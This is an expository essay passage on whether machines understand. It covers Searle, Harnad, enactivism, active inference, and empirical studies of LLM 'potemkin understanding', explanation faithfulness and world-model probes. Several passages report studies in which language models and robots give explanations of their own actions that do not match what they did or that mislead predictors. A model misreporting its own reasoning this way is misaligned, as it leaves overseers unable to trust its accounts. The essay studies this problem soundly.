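Searle answers that a camera only supplies more symbols. He imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from its camera and some of those he sends out drive its motors. He doesn't know this, and he follows the rules as before. If we found out that a robot worked this way, he says, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy", however natural its behaviour had seemed. He also points out that the robot reply gives up part of strong AI, since it admits that understanding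 requires causal relations with the world as well as a program.

Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the idea that thinking is computation, accepted that a man shuffling symbols in a robot's head is the wrong kind of link between the symbols and the world. But he argued that Searle can't conclude from this that every link would fail. He admitted that nobody knew what the right links were. A defender of the robot can add that Searle's man does only part of the robot's work, because the camera turns light into signals before he handles them. If he did the camera's job too, he would have to look at the hamburger himself, and he might then work out what the symbol stood for.

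Harnad (1990) gives the most developed account of the missing link in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He accepts Searle's argument against systems that only manipulate symbols, and compares them to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains words using only other words, so the learner never connects the word for "horse" to an actual horse.

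Harnad's solution starts with the senses. A system forms internal copies of what reaches its sensors, which let it judge how alike two views are. It then learns to filter these copies down to the features that reliably separate horses from everything it might confuse with them, and attaches a name to the result. Harnad suggests neural networks for this job. Once "horse" and "stripes" have such connections, the system can combine the names:

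$$\text{zebra} = \text{horse} \;\&\; \text{stripes}$$

Someone who has seen horses and stripes but never a zebra could recognise one after being told that it looks like a striped horse. A robot that had learned to detect cups and wetness could likewise pick out its first wet cup from a description.

Harnad's proposed behavioural test for grounding is whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. If engineers label one of the colour reader's internal states "heavy", the label looks accurate in a warehouse until somebody repaints the boxes. The state actually responds to red paint, and only the engineers connected it with weight. A false claim that a robot's symbols are grounded can therefore lead to dropped boxes.

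But Harnad concedes that passing this test would be "no guarantee" that the system has captured subjective meaning. The robot could still lack what Searle says it lacks, and no result with painted boxes could show whether it does.

### What matters to an organism

Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, had been criticising AI since 1965 on related grounds. He argued that people cope with the world through skills and a shared background that nobody can write down as explicit rules. In a passage quoted in Components' *Building Heideggerian AI*, he says that the meaningful things around us "are not a model of the world stored in our mind or brain" but the world itself. A cook reaching for a cup deals with the cup itself and already sees it as something to drink from.

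This idea comes from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. Some roboticists tried to build machines in its spirit, with no stored model. Dreyfus thought they had not gone far enough, and in the full title of *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) he calls for AI that follows Heidegger more closely. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus*, he believed that human-like intelligence would require a body and a social upbringing more or less like ours.

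Enactive philosophers such as Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo start from simpler creatures. Thompson uses an example from the biologist Francisco Varela, in which bacteria swim towards a higher concentration of sugar. Chemists can describe the sugar without mentioning bacteria, but it is *food* only in relation to an organism that needs it. A bacterium needs it because it continually rebuilds its own membrane and other parts, and falls apart if it stops. Things are therefore good or bad for the bacterium whether or not anyone is watching. Di Paolo adds that staying alive is all or nothing, so it can't by itself make one living state better than another. The organism must also detect when it is approaching the limits of what it can survive, and act to avoid them.

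On this view, a warehouse robot that minimises its prediction error has no such stake. If its battery runs out, it stops until somebody plugs it in, then carries on as the same robot. If it drops a cup, the failure matters to the person who wanted the cup, not to the robot. Its software can store a large penalty for dropping things, but an engineer chose the number and could reverse its sign without harming the robot.

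This objection applies more to present robots than to machines in general. The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that a robot with several layers of bodily regulation might have a basis for emotion and meaning. It is hard to say how much of its body a robot would have to maintain before things mattered to it, and we can't tell from the example of the bacterium.

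### Active inference and the thermostat

Supporters of *active inference*, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, have an answer to the charge that prediction involves no stake. They treat perception and action as two ways of reducing one quantity, the free energy:

$$F = -\log_2 p(o) + \sum_s q(s)\,\log_2 \frac{q(s)}{p(s \mid o)}$$

Here $o$ is a sensor reading, $s$ is a possible state of the world and $q$ is the system's belief. The term $-\log_2 p(o)$ is the surprisal of the reading. The sum measures how far the belief is from the exact Bayesian update, and is zero when the two agree. A system can reduce $F$ by revising its belief, or by acting so that it gets less surprising readings.

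The link with survival comes from the choice of $p$. A human being's model gives a high probability to a body temperature near 37 degrees, so cold is surprising, and fetching a coat reduces the surprise. Suppose, similarly, that a robot's model gives a probability of 0.99 to a battery level above 20 percent. A level above that has a surprisal of about 0.01 bits, and a lower one has about 6.6 bits. If the robot keeps sorting boxes, it has a 0.3 chance of running low, so its expected surprisal is about 2.0 bits. If it goes to the charger, the chance is 0.02 and the expected surprisal is about 0.15 bits. It therefore goes to the charger. (The full theory also favours actions that provide information.)

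On this account, a low reading means something to the robot because it departs from the states the robot acts to stay in. The 0.99 describes what the robot works to bring about, not what it forecasts. Its forecast of running low while it sorts is 0.3. Anyone checking the robot's calibration has to distinguish the two, because a robot with a broken charger could go on "expecting" a full battery while correctly forecasting an empty one.

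One objection is that a thermostat would qualify too. We can describe it as assigning a probability of 0.99 to the room being between 19 and 21 degrees, and as switching on the heating to reduce its expected surprisal, even though it calculates neither the probability nor the surprisal. Harnad similarly notes that we can interpret a thermostat as following a rule that it doesn't represent anywhere.

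Searle discussed thermostats long before active inference, because the computer scientist John McCarthy had written that they can have beliefs. Searle thought that a theory that attributes beliefs to "the hunk of metal on the wall" is refuted by doing so, though he acknowledged that he gave no argument for this. His further point, that such a theory can no longer explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, is harder to dismiss.

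Michael Kirchhoff, Friston and others have replied by distinguishing simple active inference from an adaptive kind, in which the system models the future consequences of its actions. The adaptive kind excludes the thermostat but includes any warehouse robot that plans with rollouts, because the robot can predict. An enactive philosopher would exclude the robot as well, since neither machine has to keep rebuilding itself to go on existing. On that view, though, things get their meaning from the system's need to maintain itself rather than from its tendency to stay in expected states.

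### Two robots that never differ

The other views connect understanding with something a robot could get wrong. The colour reader mispredicts repainted boxes, and a robot with no grasp of friction makes mistakes with glossy paint. Searle's argument does not, because he stipulates that the behaviour is perfect. He says that two systems could both pass the test of conversation while only one understands.

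Conversation is a fairly narrow test. Harnad, in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, describes a series of stricter ones, from exchanging messages like a pen pal, through everything a body can sense and do, to the fine detail of what happens inside. Suppose two robots match in everything they sense and do. One is a living thing that dies if it fails to maintain itself, and the other runs a program that shuts it down for good whenever the first would have died. If $h$ is any history of readings and actions, and $a$ is any next action, then

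$$P(a \mid h, \text{understands}) = P(a \mid h, \text{does not understand})$$

If a forecaster already knows how both robots respond to each history, learning which one understands can't improve the Brier score of any forecast of what either will do. Searle allowed that the dummy could be a skilful driver, so self-driving cars don't refute the Chinese room, although Paul Thagard has said they do.

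Dreyfus is a partial exception, because he also made a testable prediction that research based on explicit rules would run into practical trouble. If a machine without a human-like body did everything we do, that would count against him. He could reply that the machine still didn't understand, but he would then be taking Searle's position.

Harnad accepts this consequence, saying in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* that no such test can guarantee a mind and that testing can only explain the body. Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, objects that this undermines Harnad's own demand for a robotic test. If no behaviour makes it even probable that a system thinks, it is unclear why testing a robot with cameras and limbs should be better than testing a system through text.

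Searle has a reasonable answer to the complaint that his kind of understanding is undetectable. He says the issue is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out whether they do. The philosopher Fred Dretske offers a helpful comparison with counterfeit money, which may look exactly like real money but has the wrong history. For Dretske, states have genuine content only if natural selection or learning produced them in the right way. He and Searle agree that an adding machine doesn't literally add, because we do the adding with it.

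People who hold this view think it adds an account of whose meanings and purposes are involved. When a robot's screen shows 0.3 beside a heavy box, the number is about a lift because people set it up and read it that way. The enactive version adds that a drop is a mistake only by somebody's standards, in this case the owner's. Searle also concludes, for psychology, that a program doesn't explain how we understand anything just by reproducing our answers. None of these claims is a forecast, though all of them could be true.

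Critics reply that understanding of this kind makes no difference to behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that evolution could not have selected for it if creatures without it behaved in the same way, and that it would be irrelevant to what we use language for. Searle can say that understanding does cause *our* behaviour, even if something else could cause the same behaviour in a machine, much as gas and electricity can both boil a kettle. But we can check whether a kettle uses gas or electricity. Searle never specified which powers of the brain produce understanding, so we wouldn't know what to look for inside a robot.

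The verdict is also too uniform to help somebody choose a robot. Searle holds that no programmed computer has any understanding at all. The weight reader and the colour reader therefore get the same verdict, although after the paint swap one drops 5 boxes and the other drops 35.

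## The view that a claim of understanding is a forecast about untested situations

The weight reader and the colour reader have identical records until somebody repaints the boxes. A warehouse manager who has to buy one of them can't use those records to work out which will keep working when something changes. If an engineer says that the weight reader understands lifting and the colour reader doesn't, the manager can treat this as advice about situations that neither robot has met.

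Queloz and Beckmann argue that we have a concept of understanding because people constantly face choices like hers.

### Whom to trust

The argument starts from the division of labour. People rely on pilots, doctors and mechanics, so they need to find those with *robust competence*, the ability to keep succeeding when conditions vary. Robust competence is hard to observe, because a passenger might see only a few of a pilot's landings, mostly in ordinary weather, where a brittle skill would produce the same results. A longer record takes a lot of work to collect and may still leave out the conditions that matter.

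Queloz and Beckmann propose that we assess robust competence indirectly, by looking for one of the things that produce it, a mental model of how the parts of a domain depend on one another. Someone with such a model can work out what to do in unfamiliar cases, and we can test for the model in a few minutes. For example, we can ask a mechanic why an engine overheats and what would happen if the thermostat stuck open, then give her an unusual fault to diagnose. Her mistakes are also informative, because people who understand tend to make errors that follow a pattern set by the simplifications in their model, while people who don't understand fail erratically. Queloz and Beckmann call this the *Proxy Hypothesis*, since the concept of understanding serves as a proxy for robust competence.

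Queloz and Beckmann build on two earlier ideas. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski observed in 2001 that we consult experts who understand a subject because they are likely to solve problems reliably. Michael Hannon argued in 2019 that the point of the concept of understanding is to pick out good explainers. Queloz and Beckmann instead treat robust competence as the main thing we are looking for, and looking for good explainers as one way to find it. Explaining also passes the competence on, so the concept helps us decide whom to learn from as well as whom to trust. They concede that some people who understand a subject very well are bad at lecturing on it.

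### Is competence all that matters?

Robert Brandom says that a student of mathematics should practise making the moves until she has mastered them, rather than wait for some "inner light" to go on. Philipp Koralus likewise holds that competence is the part of understanding worth caring about, in machines as well as people.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that competence concerns what an agent does, while understanding concerns how its mind is organised. Achilles, for example, may win his battles mainly through strength and reflexes. Similarly, a robot with very sticky finger pads might lift boxes with any kind of paint without having a good model of anything. Two agents with the same record can also differ internally in ways that affect how they handle new cases.

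Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, give an example of this kind of dispute. One program predicts how far an object falls by looking up past observations, and gets 83 percent of a test right. Another uses the formula

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

and gets only 76 percent, because it ignores air resistance. If performance is what understanding consists in, the table understands falling better. If performance is only evidence of the right internal structure, the formula may. Chen and colleagues don't take a side, but they want anyone who reports a test score to say which of these they mean.

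Moving the test to the Moon shows why the structure might matter. An object that falls about 19.6 metres in two seconds on Earth falls about 3.2 metres there. Changing one number, $g$, corrects the formula, whereas every entry in the table is wrong.

I think Brandom and Koralus are right that the manager ultimately wants robust competence, and that she would need no proxy if she could observe it directly. Engineers can also copy a robot's software and run it through thousands of simulated lifts overnight, which they can't do with a pilot. This weakens the argument that a record is too laborious to collect. But the simulations contain only the changes that somebody thought to include, so she still needs some reason to expect the robot to succeed under other changes.

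### Why a machine's understanding may be opaque

The signs that we look for in people may depend on what shapes human understanding. Queloz and Beckmann identify four pressures on it:

- *Predictivity*: a model has to anticipate what will happen.
- *Storability and manipulability*: it has to fit in memory and be simple enough to use in thought.
- *Demonstrability*: its owner has to be able to display it quickly to earn trust.
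- *Transmissibility*: it has to pass through the narrow channel of conversation to a student.

Kepler's laws do well on all four. Besides predicting well, they are easy to remember, an astronomer can show her expertise by citing them, and a teacher can explain them in a lesson. Queloz and Beckmann represent the trade-off by adding a weight, $\lambda$, to the description length of a model $M$:

$$L(D_{\text{future}} \mid M) + \lambda L(M)$$

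Here $\lambda$ sets how much the model's own brevity counts. The need to demonstrate and teach what we know pushes $\lambda$ up.

A network trained only to predict is under much less pressure to keep its model simple. It has to fit on its hardware, and engineers may penalise complexity, but it never has to convince a passenger or teach an apprentice. Queloz and Beckmann therefore expect many such systems to have *opaque understanding*, which combines high predictive power with a model too complicated to communicate but still counts as understanding by their definition. For example, a robot could cope with every change of paint but be unable to state a principle that explains how.

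Language models can produce the opposite error. They learn from explanations that people wrote, so they may be able to repeat a good explanation without the model of the subject that its author needed to write it. Suppose 90 percent of robustly competent mechanics can explain the overheating well, and 20 percent of brittle ones can. If we start with even odds, then by Bayes' rule a good explanation raises the probability that a mechanic is robust from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. Now suppose that some kind of machine explains it well 95 percent of the time if it is robust and 90 percent if it is brittle. The same explanation then raises the probability only to about 0.51. Our experience with people is little help in estimating the percentages for machines, so someone has to measure them.

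### Stating a concept and applying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, compared how well language models state concepts with how well they apply them. They reason that exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a few regular ways. A student who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. The researchers call a set of questions a *keystone* if no person could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. If a machine can answer them all correctly and still misunderstand the concept, it gives only an illusion of understanding, which they call a *potemkin* after the sham villages.

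"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. It treated a correct definition as the keystone, meaning the answer that would indicate understanding in a person. The models got 94.2 percent of the definitions right. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly by judging whether examples fitted, writing an example under given constraints, and editing one so that it did or didn't fit. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to rhyme when it had to use the scheme, and then correctly judged that its words didn't rhyme.

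The models failed 40 percent of both the writing tasks and the editing tasks. They were wrong about 28 percent of the time when judging examples. The reported rate for judging is 0.55 because it uses a scale where 1 means guessing.

In a separate test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify it as one or the other. On the same kind of scale, GPT-4o's rate of self-contradiction was 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 still failed 39 percent of the writing tasks and 52 percent of the editing tasks, so a model's answers can be consistent with each other even when it applies a concept badly.

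The comparison with people is the weak point, because Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to a human group, though they do present examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. Many students memorise a definition but can't use it. If people who define these concepts correctly failed a fifth of the tasks, a definition would be a poor sign of understanding in them too. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates probably don't describe current ones. A more lasting problem may be that when a model defines nearly every concept correctly, a correct definition does little to show which concepts it can apply.

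A failed test can also mislead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction between *competence*, an underlying capacity, and *performance*, how that capacity shows on one occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstood the wording of the question. Tests of grammar can mislead in a similar way. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared the grammatical knowledge implicit in models' probabilities with the knowledge they showed when asked. For the languages with the most training data, the implicit score was higher by 0.473 for the smallest Gemma 3 base model and by 0.070 for the largest, so asking questions greatly underestimated the small model's knowledge.

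Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, found gaps in both directions between a language model's actions and the reasons it gave for them.

| Task | Actions that worked | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Making compiled programs run faster | 72% | 41% |
| Choosing settings for training a neural network | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler run, the model's plan was to reduce cache misses. The program sped up by about 1 percent, but the rate of cache misses barely changed. In a training run, its diagnosis of the instability was correct, but its remedy raised the error from 0.77 to 1.17. Chacón Sartori warns that the pattern may not extend beyond these two tasks, and that an explanation can match the measurements by coincidence. Still, anyone who had judged the model by its explanations would have trusted it more on the task where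 it did worse.

### Whether explanations help predict a machine

The manager can put up with a robot that explains friction badly if its explanations help her predict what it will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 language models. A model made a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. A second model then predicted the first one's decision about a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

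$$\frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 84 percent, they deliver a fifth of the possible gain. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent of what was possible. A model's own explanations also helped more than those another model wrote for the same decision, even when the other model was stronger. But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women, on the principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

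These decisions concerned short, standardised descriptions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and found that explanations from two Qwen models did not help predictors. After the models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. These explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones. That is discouraging, because the manager would most like explanations to help her anticipate unusual behaviour.

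### Robots that explain themselves in words

A robot's explanation also has to match what the robot does. A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, and some write out their reasoning before they act. *Do What You Say* (2025) points out that the written plan may not match the results of the robot's movements.

Changing a robot's written reasoning can test whether that reasoning affects what the robot does. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) ran this test in simulation, on tasks where only the instruction determined the goal, and found that the reasoning did affect this robot's actions. Corrupting the instruction made the robot fail much more often. When the experimenters kept the corrupted instruction but inserted the reasoning the robot had written for the correct one, its success rate rose by 47.8 percentage points.

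That result may not hold for other robots. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) cautions that correcting a robot's reasoning can leave its actions unchanged. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes, one with further training to follow better paths. That version's paths often improved even when its stated reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The researchers then trained a planner to give reasons that fitted the scene and one another. If a car says it is changing lanes because of a fallen tree, it should stay in its lane once the tree is edited out of the image. They report that, on rare altered scenes of this kind, the trained planner was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading existing model.

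The evidence from language models is therefore mainly a warning about talking robots, since a robot adds another way for what a system says to differ from what it can do. The evidence hardly applies to a silent robot like the weight reader, but an engineer can still pose a counterfactual by showing the robot a repainted box and reading its forecast.

Engineers can also examine a model's internal workings. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that researchers can alter a network's internal states directly and precisely, which nobody can do with a person. Researchers look for internal features that stand for a single property, connections that track the state of the world, and compact circuits that replace memorised facts. For a robot with opaque understanding, this inspection could replace the conversation in which a human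 expert shows what she knows. But it takes far longer, and conversation was appealing as a proxy partly because it was quick.

### Scoring a claim of understanding

If Queloz and Beckmann are right, a claim of understanding can be true or false. Someone who makes one asserts that a system has a model with the right structure, and implicitly forecasts that the system will stay competent in new situations. The weight reader's 0.9 is a forecast about a box, while the engineer's claim implies that the weight reader's forecasts will stay accurate after a change.

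The claim can be scored only if the engineer states in advance which changes she means, what counts as staying competent, and how probable she thinks success is. Suppose she examines 20 robots with identical records. She says that ten of them understand lifting and gives each a 0.8 chance of coping with a new warehouse. She gives each of the other ten a 0.3 chance. If eight of the first ten and three of the others cope, her Brier score is 0.185. Giving all 20 robots the same probability could have scored no better than about 0.248, so her claims added information that the records lacked. If instead six of the first ten and five of the others cope, she scores 0.285, and the manager would have done better to ignore her. Twenty robots are too few to rule out luck in either case.

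A single result can't show whether a robot understood. A robot with a good model of lifting may fail because its motor wears out, and one with sticky fingers may succeed without a good model. Scores over many robots, though, show whether the engineer's claims are useful. If she says that every robot she sells understands its surroundings and gives each a 0.8 chance of success, her forecasts have no resolution, so they don't help the manager choose which robot to buy.

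## Does accurate prediction bring the underlying law with it?

An engineer who says her robot understands lifting may be relying only on its record of accurate predictions. She may think that a network could not predict so many lifts so well without learning the law behind them. Researchers have tested this idea on networks that predict the motion of planets, whose law we know exactly, and on networks that predict what happens next in a video.

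### Learning the orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets around a sun. They recorded the positions at regular intervals, rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. This measure compares the squared errors with the spread of the data:

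$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is an actual value, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ is the average. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

A high $R^2$ is easier to get here than it looks, because planets don't move far between readings. A rule that predicts each planet will stay where it was last seen would score about 0.998, based on the errors that Vafa and colleagues report. But the transformer had clearly learned a lot about orbits, because its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that rule's for the next reading, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 readings ahead.

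In Newton's mechanics, the next position depends only on the *state*, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues asked whether the network had organised what it learned around this state.

### The inductive bias probe

A few examples always fit many possible rules, so every learner has to favour some rules over others when it generalises to new cases. These preferences are its *inductive bias*. A physicist who sees the value of an unknown quantity for a few orbits will probably guess that it depends on mass, distance and speed. The *inductive bias probe* tests whether a network generalises in the same way.

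The experimenters choose what counts as the state and make up many small datasets in which the right answer depends only on the state. They *fine-tune* a separate copy of the network on each dataset (train it a little further), then compare the copies' answers on new inputs. If the network relies on the state, each copy should give the same answer for two inputs in the same state, and the copies should often give different answers for inputs in different states. For example, a drawer is in the same state whether somebody pushed its latch down or it fell by itself. A network that often gave different answers for the two drawers would not be relying on the latch.

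For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Five wrong laws of gravity

In a more direct test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of gravity between a planet and its sun. Newton's law is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

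where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance and $G$ is a constant. A *symbolic regression* program then searched for a short formula that matched the network's predictions. It did this for five samples of the data and found five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

The right-hand side of this formula always lies between 0.54 and 1, so the force varies by less than a factor of two. The force also doesn't depend on distance, whereas in reality the force on a planet ten times as far away is a hundredth as strong. Two of the other formulas have the same defects.

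Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. This fits Freeborn's expectation that networks learn piecemeal, but the five formulas don't show that the network contains five laws. The samples were drawn at random from the same test data, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If those predictions followed no simple law, the search could easily return a different strange formula for each sample.

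They also checked whether the task was possible by giving a very simple program the true state and having it predict each force from the two most similar examples. The same search recovered Newton's law from the program's predictions all five times, so the examples were good enough for a learner that started with the true state.

Vafa and colleagues found a clue in Othello to what the networks learn instead. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal next move. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions often had some squares wrong but still gave the right set of legal moves. The network had learned as much about the board as its training task required. Similarly, a robot that only has to predict whether drawers open doesn't need to distinguish a latched drawer from one glued shut until it has to open one.

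### Whether the fine-tuning was at fault

A network might contain the law and still fail these tests because the fine-tuning didn't bring it out. Vafa and colleagues' own results give some support to this worry. They showed three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet and the force at ten points along it, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other points were poor. But these models had trained on a lot of text about physics and could surely have stated Newton's law, so their failure shows only that they didn't apply it here.

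The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. When the number of Othello examples increased from 10 to 500, the transformer's score for telling different boards apart rose from 0.36 to 0.85, while its score for treating identical boards alike fell from 0.86 to 0.58.

The Othello transformer also did no better on the probe than a transformer with random starting weights. Yet when both learned to judge which player had more pieces on the board, the one trained on moves was right 96 percent of the time and the other 75 percent, so the first had learned something useful about the board that the probe missed. But across the five types of network in the study, those with better probe scores tended to do better on new tasks about the board. A low score is therefore evidence that a network lacks the state, but not proof.

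### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) blame the way Vafa's team represented the positions. Each of the 7,000 bins had its own list of numbers, set randomly at the start of training, so the lists did not initially reflect which bins were close together in space.

To see how much of this the network had worked out, Liu and colleagues used a *linear probe*. A linear probe looks for a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that matches some quantity:

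$$\hat y = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of internal numbers, and the researcher chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best fit the quantity. For the positions in Vafa's network, the best fit had an $R^2$ of about 0.86, with a typical error of 37 percent of the spread in the positions. The fit turned a circular orbit into four blurry clouds. A network can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance without accurate positions.

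Liu and colleagues therefore trained new transformers on unbinned coordinates. At first, small errors built up during rollouts and sent the predicted planets into the sun or off to infinity. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the networks much more stable. The researchers then varied the *context*, the number of past positions a network receives.

Two past positions are enough in principle, because gravity determines how a planet's velocity changes. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

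$$r_{i+1} \approx 2r_i - r_{i-1} - \frac{GM\,r_i}{|r_i|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

where $r_i$ is the planet's position relative to the sun and $M$ is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Take a planet on a circular orbit at coordinates (1, 0), with $GM = 1$ and a time step of 0.2. A straight line would bring its first coordinate to 1.020. Gravity subtracts 0.040, which gives the correct value of 0.980.

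With this short context, a linear probe could recover the force from the network almost perfectly. With a context of 100 positions, it could instead recover the size and orientation of the ellipse that Kepler used to describe a planet's orbit.

| Context | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for the ellipse | Error in longer forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

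The differences in $R^2$ are larger than they seem. The typical error is 32 percent of the spread at an $R^2$ of 0.9 and about 3 percent at 0.999.

### Why the network with the law predicts worse

The network that encodes the force makes worse forecasts because it is more sensitive to small errors. In a rollout, it has to work out the planet's velocity from only two of its earlier predictions. If each coordinate in those predictions is off by about 0.01, the next prediction is off by about 0.022, because errors in the formula above grow by a factor of $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.2$. If the planet continued at the mistaken velocity for ten steps, it would be off by about 0.15.

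The network with 100 positions can average such errors out. If the sun's mass and position are fixed, four numbers describe the ellipse and where the planet is on it, and 100 positions provide 200 coordinates for estimating those four numbers. With the same errors of 0.01, a good fit would typically be off by about 0.0014 along the part of the orbit already seen.

The network that didn't learn the law forecasts better, so it is the better choice as long as the planets' orbits stay undisturbed. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model that has learned the mechanism, as the other network has, can handle situations far outside its training, where a model that fits curves will fail. Their experiments don't test this.

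Even some simple changes to the system would probably make the network's predictions inaccurate. In Liu's data every planet orbited a sun of the same mass, so the network could learn the force at each position without learning how mass affects it. Two positions show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, but not the sun's mass. If the sun became twice as heavy, the two-position network would keep applying the old force. A network with a longer context could in principle infer the new mass from how sharply the path curves, but it never had to do so in Liu's data.

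A linear probe also shows only that information is present in a network, not that the network uses it. For example, a probe might find the brightness of the room in a robot's vision network even if brightness never affected its forecasts. In this case, rearranging the formula above gives the direction and strength of the force as a weighted sum of three successive positions. If a layer held the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next, a linear probe could read the force along each axis from them, however the network made that prediction. The overall strength of the force is better evidence because it isn't a weighted sum of positions. To show that the network uses the force, researchers could increase the internal signal for it and check whether the predicted path bends more, much as Li's team did with Othello positions.

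Defenders of compact prediction have always used Kepler's laws as an example of understanding, so they can say that the network with the ellipses understands orbits and is also the better forecaster. Those who define understanding as knowledge of interventions want a model of what would change if the sun were heavier, which neither network seems to have. Richens's theorems don't help them, because the theorems apply to agents that act, and these networks only predict. Those who require explanation can accept that the force explains the ellipse, but we have no evidence that the two-position network could derive one from the other.

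### Surprise at impossible events

Robots work with everyday objects such as boxes and balls, whose physics is harder to write down than that of planets. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) studied V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting a compressed representation of hidden parts of videos rather than their pixels.

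One test for networks is adapted from research on infants, who look longer at events that seem impossible. The network receives two nearly identical videos, such as one in which a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again, and one in which it never does. The network's prediction error stands in for surprise, and the network passes if the error is larger for the impossible video.

V-JEPA chose correctly for 98 percent of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark and for 66 and 62 percent on two others. Guessing would give 50 percent. Even a version trained on only 128 hours of unique video scored above 70 percent on the properties IntPhys tests. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can acquire an understanding of intuitive physics through prediction, without built-in knowledge of objects.

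Garrido and colleagues also report that V-JEPA did little better than chance on collisions and on whether solid objects can pass through each other. It could predict only as an observer and couldn't take an action into account, which is the ability a robot most needs to push a box. They cite a 2024 study by Kang and others, on how far video generators are from being world models, among the earlier evidence that such tasks were difficult even for leading models.

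V-JEPA's accuracy fell from 98 percent to 54 percent on a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). *IntPhys 2* uses realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of sight. Its videos are grouped in fours, so that the same motion is possible in one pair and impossible in the other. For instance, a ball can roll straight along an open path but not through a brick. V-JEPA's successor, V-JEPA 2, reached 58 percent, and people got 96 percent right. The claim that V-JEPA understands intuitive physics was inaccurate if we treat it as a forecast about new scenes.

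Work from 2026 suggests that prediction error is often a poor measure of surprise at broken physical laws. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. The ball then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. They measured the average prediction error of a large version of V-JEPA 2:

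| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible, higher error | impossible, lower error |
| Opening | impossible, higher error | possible, lower error |

The network's error was higher whenever the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. An experimenter who had tested only the opening would have concluded that the network had learned that balls need support. Hristov and colleagues also used separate scenes to choose an error cutoff above which an event would count as impossible. The cutoff gave 81 percent accuracy for the opening but only 27 percent for the platform, where it flagged every ball that stopped normally as impossible.

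They also ran a linear probe on the same network with the IntPhys 2 videos. It distinguished possible from impossible events 58 percent of the time, whereas simple statistics about colour and movement did no better than chance. The network therefore contains a little information about what is possible, but its prediction error doesn't reliably reflect that information, and the probe doesn't show what the network does with it.

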